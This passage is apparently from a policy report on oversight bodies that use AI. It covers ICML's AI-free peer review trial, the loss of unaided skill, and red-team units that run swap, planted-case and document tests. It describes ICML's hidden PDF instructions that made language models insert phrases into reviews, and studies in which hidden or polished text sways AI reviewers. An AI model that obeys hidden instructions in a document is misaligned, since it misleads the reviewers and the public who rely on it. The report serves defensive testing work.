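The most extensive recent trial of AI-free review took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers for its 2026 meeting. ICML set two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy prohibited it, except incidentally in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use models to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to summarise the paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

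Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers in the main track. Those who did also had to be willing to review other people's papers without AI. Of the reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 50% accepted either. The organisers matched papers with compatible reviewers and gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the conservative one.

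To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each paper, invisible to a person, for a language model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers checked every case by hand and deleted the reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, because 398 of the 506 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. They removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of each person's reviews had failed the test.

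The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, but the test missed many violations. It mostly caught people who gave the PDF to a model and copied the answer, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of reviewers who had not been caught. Of those under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using AI. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used it, yet the hidden phrases appeared in only about 2.9% of that group's reviews.

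### What the randomised comparison found

Kim, Deng and colleagues also ran two randomised comparisons and found almost no effect on decisions or scores. In the first, they took the papers whose authors allowed either policy and moved a random 10% to the conservative one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 moved papers and 26.5% of the 15,191 others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively.

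They then randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either. On the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer in both comparisons.

These results should only partly reassure a regulator. Even the permissive policy banned asking a model for its judgement, which is the use a regulator should worry about most, so the trial provides little evidence about AI that proposes grades. The average difference could also be zero because some papers gained from AI and others lost.

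Weak compliance also makes the results harder to interpret. In the second comparison, a program that detects AI-written text classed 48% of reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, and 35% under the permissive policy. If the true difference in AI use was also 13 points, the effect of using AI could be as large as 0.071/0.13, or about 0.55 points out of 6, and still fit the results. The survey answers imply a gap of 69 points, which would lower this limit to about 0.1. The true limit is uncertain because both the detector and people's reports of their own rule-breaking are imperfect.

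NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, designed a trial that could be more informative. It randomly assigns each paper to unaided review, review with a built-in language model, or review with the same model and more structured guidance. The software logs every exchange with the model, and senior reviewers rate the reviews without knowing how they were produced. NeurIPS had published no results by early December 2026.

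### Reviewers, civil servants and judges

Peer reviewers differ from an oversight body's staff in ways that affect compliance. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid. At ICML, many reviewed only because they had submitted a paper. They also worked on their own computers, whereas a regulator can block AI tools on office machines, log what staff do and discipline those who break the rules.

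Paid staff break such rules too. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. The ICML reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, time pressure and unclear rules, all of which are common in public bodies. A regulator should therefore give staff more time for AI-free cases, or some will secretly use AI to keep up.

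Judges are harder to supervise than civil servants, because a court that monitored how they reach decisions would threaten their independence. An AI-free track for judges would rely on trust, as ICML's mostly did. But judges usually have to give public reasons that a higher court can examine, and they risk their reputations if a chatbot turns out to have written those reasons.

### When the filing itself was written with AI

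A reviewer who uses no AI may still be reading text that a model wrote. NeurIPS ran the text detector on 969 papers submitted to its 2026 position paper track and found signs of AI writing throughout 28% of them. The invented regulator has the same problem with the 3,000 reports that companies draft with AI. If a draft leaves out an important detail, neither reviewer will know, and comparing their grades won't reveal the omission.

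For part of the sample, the regulator should therefore ask the company for the original logs and messages and have the unaided reviewer grade the incident from those. This would take much longer, so the regulator might manage only a few dozen reports a year.

Less evidence supports the related worry that AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-written text. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward weak papers in general, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Because AI-assisted papers were more often weak, these reviewers at first seemed to favour them especially. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so some of this leniency may come from the kind of reviewer who uses it. Leniency toward weak work would still be a serious fault in a regulator, whether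 or not AI helped write the report under review.

### Delay, cost and accuracy

If AI saves reviewers 26% of their time, as in the court experiment, unaided review takes about 35% longer. At the earlier figures of 250 reports and $75,000 a year per reviewer, the designs would cost the invented regulator roughly this much:

| Design | Reports decided without AI | Extra reviewers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
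| Random sample, compared with all other reports | 840 | 1.2 | $90,000 |
| Random sample of one developer's reports, graded both ways | 260 | 1.4 | $105,000 |
| All of that developer's reports, graded both ways | 600 | 3.2 | $245,000 |
| Review on request, if 29% of reports require it, as at ICML | 2,900 | 4.1 | $305,000 |

A random sample of either kind costs 3% to 4% of what the regulator spends on reviewers. It would cost a busy court even less. According to Worledge and colleagues, staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year, spending about four minutes on each. Reviewing 5% of them without AI would take 100 hours, about 26 hours more than with AI.

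Grading reports both with and without AI need not delay results. The regulator can issue the AI-assisted grade at once and correct it later, unless a penalty depends on the grade.

The more serious objection is that unaided people may make worse decisions. King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of academic articles beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Human review in the Los Angeles court also missed errors. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

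An unaided grade is therefore useful as a second opinion, but the regulator shouldn't treat it as the correct answer. This is a reason to limit the AI-free track to a small random sample and a short list of reserved decisions. If a third of all cases went through it, the regulator might become more independent but make more mistakes.

### Rights to human review

Several laws give people a right to human review, but the best-known ones don't require the human to work without AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When it allows such a decision, the person affected can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the restriction to credit scores on which a lender "draws strongly", so a token human signature may not be enough.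 But the regulation still allows an official who seriously reconsiders a case to read an AI summary first.

Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on those systems too much. The mammogram experiment suggests that awareness is a much weaker protection than hiding the system's output from reviewers.

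ICML's option for authors goes further than either law, and it shows that an institution can offer AI-free review to thousands of people at once. The option would be risky for a regulator of companies, because a company that had left something out of a report might ask for AI-free review on the grounds that a hurried person is less likely than an AI to notice the omission. The regulator could instead give this right to people harmed by an incident, who have no reason to want a careless review.

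## Keeping the skill to work without AI

AI-free samples, reserved decisions and manual fallback all depend on staff who can still do the work unaided. Manual fallback is an organisation's tested ability to keep working when its AI is unavailable or distrusted. A contingency plan may rely on experienced staff to take over, even if they have not read a full incident report for three years.

Staff who have kept their skill will still work more slowly without AI. If unaided review takes 35% longer, the invented regulator's 40 reviewers can handle only 74% of their usual reports. In a 19-day cut-off like the one in June 2026, about 520 reports would arrive and about 135 would still be unreviewed at the end.

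### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat skill as a stock that runs down unless the organisation tops it up. Their model works as follows:

1. Reviewers' skill, an automated checker and basic evidence such as simple tests all provide information about whether a case contains an error. The more information there is in total, the more errors the organisation catches.
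2. Staff lose a fixed share of their skill in each period. Practice and training replace it, but only from the next period onwards.
3. Practice costs money because people work more slowly than the AI. The organisation buys as much practice and training as it thinks worthwhile, given the harm that missed errors cause.
4. When the checker improves, it catches more of the errors that skilled people would have caught. An extra unit of skill now prevents fewer errors, so the organisation buys less of it.
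5. When the checker fails, only the basic evidence and the remaining skill are left.

Nobody in this model is careless. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the checker usually works. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
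|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with invented parameters. It assumes that staff lose 15% of their skill per period and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, far more often than most commercial AI. If outages were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to practise.

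Averaged over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for skill, and some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable.

An oversight body probably has less incentive to practise than the organisations in the table, which bear all the harm from their mistakes. When a regulator misses a violation, most of the harm falls on the public. In the simulation, an organisation that used the middle checker and bore only 30% of the harm caught 23% of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 50% for one that bore all the harm.

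### Turning a target into a level of skill

To say how much skill is enough, Gan and Gan use a standard measure called d′ ("d prime"), which describes how well someone can tell cases with an error from cases without one. Suppose each report arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and reports that hide a violation arouse more on average. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A reviewer who is only guessing has a d′ of 0. The formula is

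d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean cases wrongly flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Counting the false alarms is essential, because a reviewer who flagged every report would catch every violation.

Suppose a body wants its staff to catch 90% of errors without AI while wrongly flagging 5% of clean cases. The required d′ is the difference between the z-scores for these two rates, 1.282 and −1.645, or about 2.93. The squared d′ values of independent sources of information add up, so their total must be about 8.56. In the simulation, untrained people contribute 0.25, so skill has to contribute 8.31. Skill contributes 2.46 in the organisation with the middle checker, which would need 3.4 times as much to meet the target.

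### How much to hold in reserve

Training that starts on the first day of an outage comes too late for the first decisions. In another example from Gan and Gan, staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10% per period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To still be at 1 for the fourth decision, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

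For the 90% target, this raises the required skill from 8.31 to 11.4. Staff with that much skill would catch about 96% of errors on the first day and 90% by the fourth period. The reserve can be smaller if trained people are already due to arrive, or if working by hand during the outage keeps staff in practice.

The 10% is an assumption, and the real figure could be very different. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted rates of forgetting to data from four fields, and the fastest was about 25 times the slowest. Those fits treat all of each observed decline as lost skill, which is disputed in at least one of the fields.

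### Doctors who stopped using AI

That field is colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

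*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises several objections to the study. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

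A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a single-centre study also found no decline in doctors' unaided work over three years, although the research team included developers of the AI.

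Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the tool. Even a temporary loss would matter to an oversight body whose access to AI was cut off, because its staff would still be used to working with it.

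Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews experiments that tested people after taking away their AI, and does not present lasting skill loss as established. It also describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI.

In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. How well they did then depended more on how much independent reasoning they had kept doing than on how often they had asked for help. If this also holds for regulators, asking reviewers to choose a grade before they see the AI's proposal would help preserve skill as well as reduce automation bias.

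### What pilots lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a 2014 NASA simulator study, pilots' hand control held up fairly well, but they sometimes struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and to recognise failed instruments. Reading incident reports is more like these mental tasks than like steering. Gan and Gan report that in another study, of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. A regulator therefore can't assume that a reviewer with 20 years in the job will keep the skill without practice.

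People are also poor judges of their own skill. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes a test of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standard required a score of 4 out of 5, but when flying on basic instruments the pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre.

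In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not determined whether the airlines had done so. Officials estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flying time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One pilot who examined others for the FAA said that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during the tests. An oversight body that merely encourages its staff to work without AI could easily end up not knowing whether they do.

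### Jobs that require practice by law

The law sets a minimum amount of practice for some jobs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, as of July 2026, an operator at a US nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan add that every operator takes an annual operating test and practises specified emergencies each year. The minimum may have changed since then, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was due to finish an overhaul of its rules by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

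The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, and allows them to do so in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more while a check pilot watches, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

The reactor rule counts shifts and the pilot rule counts takeoffs and landings, but neither specifies how much of this work people must do without automation. An oversight body that copied them would have to add that only cases handled without AI count. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people, but it doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

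### A programme for 40 reviewers

For the invented regulator, a programme modelled on these rules would have four parts.

The first is a minimum amount of casework done without AI. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, each report takes a reviewer 7.2 hours with AI and about 9.7 without. Applying the reactor operators' minimum of 56 hours a quarter would mean about six unaided reports a quarter, or 24 a year. Staff already grade some reports without AI so that the regulator can compare their judgments with AI-assisted ones, and these reports should count towards the minimum.

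The second is a regular test on reports whose correct grades the regulator already knows, some of which contain a planted fault such as a missing detail. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would measure d′ to within a standard error of about 0.25. Grading 200 reports unaided would take one reviewer more than a year, but 40 reviewers could grade five each and pool the results. The pooled results would give a rough measure of the regulator's skill, but not of any one reviewer's. If the reviewers caught half of the faults, the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The test would therefore detect a collapse in skill, but it would detect a slow decline only if the regulator combined several years of results. Running the AI on the same reports would also show whether it had become worse.

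The third part is supervised return, in which reviewers who fall below the minimum, perhaps after long leave, would work without AI for 40 hours alongside a colleague who has kept in practice.

Finally, the regulator should hold outage drills, switching off all its AI, including any standby model, for two days without warning. The surprise is important because, as another NASA study found in 2013, pilots' responses to the predictable emergencies they practise in training may not carry over to real flights. A drill would also reveal practical problems, such as case files that staff can open only through the vendor's software.

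| Part | Assumption | Extra reviewers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided casework | 24 reports per reviewer | 1.3 | $100,000 |
| Tests on known reports | 5 reports per reviewer | 1.1 | $80,000 |
| Supervised return | 6 returns | 0.2 | $15,000 |
| Outage drills | 2 drills of two days | 0.2 | $15,000 |
| Total | | 2.8 | $210,000 |

The total is 7% of what the regulator spends on reviewers. It falls to about $120,000, or 4%, if the regulator already pays for a random sample of 840 unaided reports.

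New recruits need separate attention because they haven't yet learned the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions institutions that require a minimum number of cases without AI before they grant access to it. If each recruit graded the first 50 reports unaided, the extra time would cost the regulator about $5,000 per person.

Reviewers can take this skill to an AI company, so a finance director might object to paying for it. In Singh and colleagues' economic model, employers underinvest in training for this reason when workers care little about how much a job teaches them. But when workers care a lot, jobs that build skill attract better people, especially if the employer can't compete on pay. Few regulators can match an AI company's salaries, so casework without AI might help them recruit, though nobody has tested this.

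### Deciding what stops first

Since unaided reviewers can't keep up with all the reports, the regulator has to decide in advance which work to put off. It could first suspend industry-wide studies and the search for similar past incidents, then postpone routine reports about incidents that are over. Reports of continuing danger would go first, followed by those with legal deadlines. Reports about the vendor that withdrew the model should not wait either, or the vendor would delay its own review by withdrawing the model.

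The regulator can also lower its threshold for suspicion. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker caught 21.5% of errors when it first failed. Accepting false alarms on 20% of clean cases instead of 5% raised this to 50.6% without any extra skill. Over a 19-day outage, the same change would lead the regulator to flag about 100 harmless reports instead of 25. It could mark flagged reports as provisionally serious and recheck them later, to avoid investigating them all at once.

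### Skills that may not be worth keeping

People have given up many skills to tools without much harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think generative AI might be different because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but they regard this as an open question. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a contribution to the colonoscopy debate, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors may move their attention to other parts. They consider this dangerous only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice without AI.

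The regulator could probably let its staff lose the ability to search thousands of old reports by hand, but it should preserve their ability to notice what a report leaves out and to judge how serious an incident is. Without those skills, they couldn't decide the correct answers for the cases the regulator uses to test a new model.

Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second checker or can safely delay its decisions. A standby model is cheaper than the programme above and would cover most cut-offs, but not a government order against all AI or the discovery that both models had been making the same mistake.

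Delay is free and works well for reports about past incidents. It works less well for investigations, because the firm under investigation often benefits from a late decision. A company that wants to launch a product before the regulator rules on its safety would welcome a three-week pause.

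## Red-team units inside oversight bodies

A red-team unit looks for failures in its own institution by testing it as an opponent would. In an oversight body that uses AI, the unit has to test the AI tool, the staff who use it and the procedure they follow, such as the rule on which reports a senior colleague must read. It therefore tests the arrangement staff use every day, whereas tests on known reports show how well they work without AI.

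The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019), which audits the US Department of Homeland Security, covertly tested airport security and traced the weaknesses it found to people, technology and procedures. At the invented regulator, a violation could get through if the model's summary omits it, if a reviewer accepts a mild grade even though the summary mentions it, or if nobody has to follow up when a company leaves a question unanswered. Replacing the model would fix only the summary, so the unit needs tests that show which step failed.

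### Swap tests

In a swap test, the unit submits the same file several times, changing only the company's name, and measures the difference in treatment. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with universities, using 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. They gave each paper an invented author from one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT, or eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos. Nine language models rated every version from 1 to 10.

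All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions, although they usually gave both versions the same rating. On rejected papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the highly ranked institution higher in 26.9% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one higher in 7.6%; the rest were ties. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 4.0% and 0.9%. The paper reports that highly ranked institutions won 92.9% of the time with Gemini, which appears to leave out ties. A regulator's board that saw only the 92.9% figure would think the bias affected nearly every case.

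The researchers also calculated a finer score, which averages the possible ratings using the probability the model assigns to each before it produces one. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B's final ratings favoured the highly ranked institution in 4.3% of comparisons and the other in 1.5%. With the finer score, these figures were 68.6% and 26.6%. The finer score is useful as an early warning, but it is weak evidence of harm because a difference of 0.01 points counts as favouring an institution. The study gives these scores only for the seven open-weight models, so access to them is another small advantage of running a model in house.

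To see whether the bias would change decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold using ratings of the papers without any named author. Gemini rated 16.7% of rejected papers above the threshold when the named author came from a highly ranked institution, and 10.3% when the author came from a lower-ranked one. Adding an author changed many decisions, and only the gap of about six points reflects the institution's rank. The method still applies to current models, but the figures may not, because the models tested were small and are now well over a year old.

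The invented regulator's unit could run a swap test as follows:

1. It picks old incident reports at random and replaces company and product names with placeholders.
2. It makes three versions of each report, one naming the model's developer and two naming different rivals.
3. It submits each version in a separate session, through the same software and prompts that reviewers use.
4. It counts how often the developer's version gets a milder or harsher grade than a rival's. Comparing the two rivals' versions shows how much grades vary for other reasons.
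5. It gives some of the versions that received different grades to different reviewers, to see whether they correct the model.

If the developer's name makes the grade milder in 7% of reports and harsher in 2%, the unit needs to run the swap test on about 280 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Grading three versions of each report costs $630 at 75 cents per reading. Finke and Casper had to correct statistically for some companies having worse news than others, but the unit doesn't, because the versions are identical except for the name. The unit also doesn't need to know the correct grades, since the test only compares grades across versions of the same report. This means the test can't reveal a model that is too lenient with everyone.

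### Planted cases

In a planted-case test, the unit mixes known violations into ordinary work without telling the staff. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, similarly projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real baggage, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) plants fictitious cases in other agencies' work. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators applied for subsidised health insurance for fictitious people. They behaved like ordinary customers and made phone calls when the website told them to. The federal marketplace approved all four applications for 2024. Of the 20 applications for 2025, 18 had led to coverage that was still active that September, at a cost to the government of more than $10,000 a month.

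The marketplace asked some of the 2024 applicants for documents to support their identity or income. GAO sent none and got the coverage anyway. A test of the software alone might have shown that it requested the right documents without revealing that nothing happened when they didn't arrive.

For the invented regulator, a planted-case test would have five steps:

1. The unit rewrites a past violation so that neither staff nor the model will recognise it, and records the correct grade in a sealed file.
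2. It submits the report through the normal portal in the name of an invented company. Only the regulator's head and one lawyer know.
3. Staff and the AI process it as usual.
4. The unit checks whether the summary mentioned the violation, whether the model proposed the right grade, whether the reviewer chose it, and whether anyone acted on it.
5. It withdraws the case before it can affect published statistics or a real company, and tells the staff what they missed.

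The fourth step is easy to neglect. Government Executive (2026) reported that in 25 of 26 tests at veterans' medical facilities, employees "did not notice or respond to" an undercover GAO investigator who was drinking from what looked like a bottle of alcohol. Employees who noticed the investigator but did not respond need different training from those who did not notice.

Adding 100 planted reports to the regulator's 10,000 would take reviewers 720 hours and cost about $30,000. If staff caught 80 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. Each reviewer would see only two or three planted reports, too few to judge any one reviewer's performance. Staff would be more likely to accept the tests if managers promised not to use them for discipline.

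### Document tests

A document test checks whether a filing's wording or hidden content can sway the AI that reads it. Wording matters because companies can now have a model polish every filing. In the example of the hypothetical regulator, companies use a model to help draft 3,000 of the reports.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) tested whether rewriting a scientific paper raises the scores AI reviewers give it. Language models rewrote 60 conference submissions without doing any new experiments, and AI reviewers scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or more emphatic words. The more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support.

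Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents. At that price, the developer that sends the invented regulator 600 reports a year could polish them all for $150 without breaking any rule. In a similar study, *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting raised the overall score of 36% of papers. Some of the rewritten papers may have been easier to read and so deserved a slightly higher score. *Review Arcade* recommends having people review both versions, which would help show whether the higher scores were deserved.

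Hidden content is text that reaches the model but a human reader is unlikely to see. ICML's organisers used it to catch reviewers who broke the ban on AI, and a company could use it to influence a regulator's model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers with added text meant to influence them. The system whose scores changed least on average still had large changes on individual papers, with a standard deviation of 2.46 points on one measure. A few reports could therefore be badly misgraded even if the average change is close to zero.

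The regulator's unit would begin with old reports that staff have already given final grades. It would write a plain version and a polished version of each, and ask a reviewer to confirm that both contain the same facts. It would then submit both to the AI and compare the summaries and grades. It would also check whether the software passes the model anything that doesn't appear on a reviewer's screen. If it does, the safest remedy is to reduce every filing to its visible text before it reaches the model. If polished wording makes grades more lenient, the regulator could replace free text with a form that asks for specific facts.

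Baumann and colleagues want conferences to run such tests before letting an AI system influence decisions. A regulator should also repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Advance notice

Mock attacks on US nuclear plants show how much a warning can distort a test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run them since 1991. The attackers try to reach the plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor. A second team of guards defends the plant during the exercise while the normal guards stay on duty.

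Until 2001, nuclear plants got up to 12 months' notice of security evaluations. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed reports on 80 of these evaluations. In 45 of them, the plant had given its guards extra training or strengthened its defences beforehand, and 10 of the 45 (22%) included at least one failed exercise, compared with 19 of the other 35 (54%). How much preparation helped is uncertain, because plants chose whether to prepare and the records were incomplete: the reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official said that 52 of the first 55 plants had used them. Plants could send the extra guards home afterwards, so the results were a poor guide to security on an ordinary day.

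Smaller leaks can also make a test unreliable. Before a 2003 test at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, two guards saw computer simulations of the planned attacks. The inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable", according to POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*. GAO reported that at some airports the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint, which may have alerted the screeners.

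Threat-led tests of banks handle secrecy better. Under CBEST, a scheme used by British financial regulators, testers imitate real attackers on a bank's live systems. A small group at the bank knows about the test without telling the staff who defend its systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires similar tests of selected financial firms, normally every three years. The British tests still find weaknesses in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

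### Who chooses the testers

In the early nuclear exercises, plants supplied off-duty guards and managers as the attackers. Few had any training in attack, and some had an interest in losing. The NRC also excluded some abilities it expected real attackers to have. The official in charge told GAO that a harder test would have produced too many failures and might have ended the programme.

Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recalls that 27 of the 57 nuclear plants given security tests by 1998 had failed. The industry pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to end the tests, and the NRC cancelled them in the summer of 1998. It brought them back after staff objected and the dispute reached the press. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a long-standing critic of the NRC.

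According to NRC records, the industry later hired the security company Wackenhut to manage the mock attackers, even though Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The NRC defended the arrangement by pointing out that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive and that nobody would attack their own workplace. These rules separated the attackers from the guards they tested, but the company still benefited if its guards did well.

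By 2025, plants were doing much better. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* rates 30 exercises that year as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. In April 2026 the commissioners decided that after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will observe exercises that the plants conduct themselves (Safford, 2026, in *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the wider overhaul keeps the goals of security inspection while using about half the resources. Lyman thinks that letting plants run the exercises gives them too many chances to bias the results, and the earlier history supports that worry.

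Under EU law, banks hire their own testers, but the largest banks must use outsiders. Other firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test.

### Whether anyone has to answer

Red-team tests are wasted if nobody has to act on the results. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA's inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a process meant to fix them. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, the process had formally resolved none of them, and deciding which office was responsible sometimes took up to seven months. All nine were still open in June 2019.

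The Federal Protective Service, whose contract guards screen visitors to US government buildings, runs hundreds of covert tests a year. GAO (2025) found that the service's data on these tests were unreliable and that it did not use them to improve training. When GAO's investigators tried to carry in batons, pepper spray or knives, guards found the items in 14 of 27 tests (*Federal Protective Service*, 2025). The House of Representatives then voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require corrective training for guards who fail covert tests (Government Executive, 2025).

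Findings also need to be reported and fixed quickly. The NRC meant to report on each nuclear exercise within 45 days but took 98 on average, and plants then had an average of 51 more days to make permanent repairs. An AI model could change twice in that time. The invented regulator should require managers to answer each of the unit's findings in writing within 30 days, name the person responsible, and keep the finding open until the unit has repeated the test.

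### The unit's own independence

A red-team unit shouldn't report to whoever bought the AI, because its findings will embarrass them. In a regulator, the unit could report to the board or the board's audit committee. Its head should have a fixed term, and its budget should cover several years, so that managers can't respond to a bad result by ending the tests.

The unit also needs the right to publish. If it reported each year how many planted violations staff missed, along with management's reply, the programme would be harder to cancel quietly. The unit should withhold the details of any weakness that hasn't been fixed, as the NRC does for serious findings, because companies that learned which wording sways the model could use it.

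If the oversight body's reviewer tool is built on one developer's model, the unit should use other developers' models to write and score its tests. A model asked to invent violations may produce ones it can easily recognise, which would make a reviewer tool built on the same model look better than it is. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did when GPT models had rewritten the papers. Running the other models in house also keeps vendors from learning which cases are planted.

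Two specialists, an engineer at $150,000 and an experienced reviewer at $75,000, plus the planted cases would cost about $255,000 a year, or 8.5% of what the regulator spends on reviewers. If four regulators shared the specialists, each would pay about $86,000, and the specialists wouldn't be judging their closest colleagues. A small body that can't afford this could run only the swap test, which would take less than $1,000 and a few days of staff time.

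### What the tests miss

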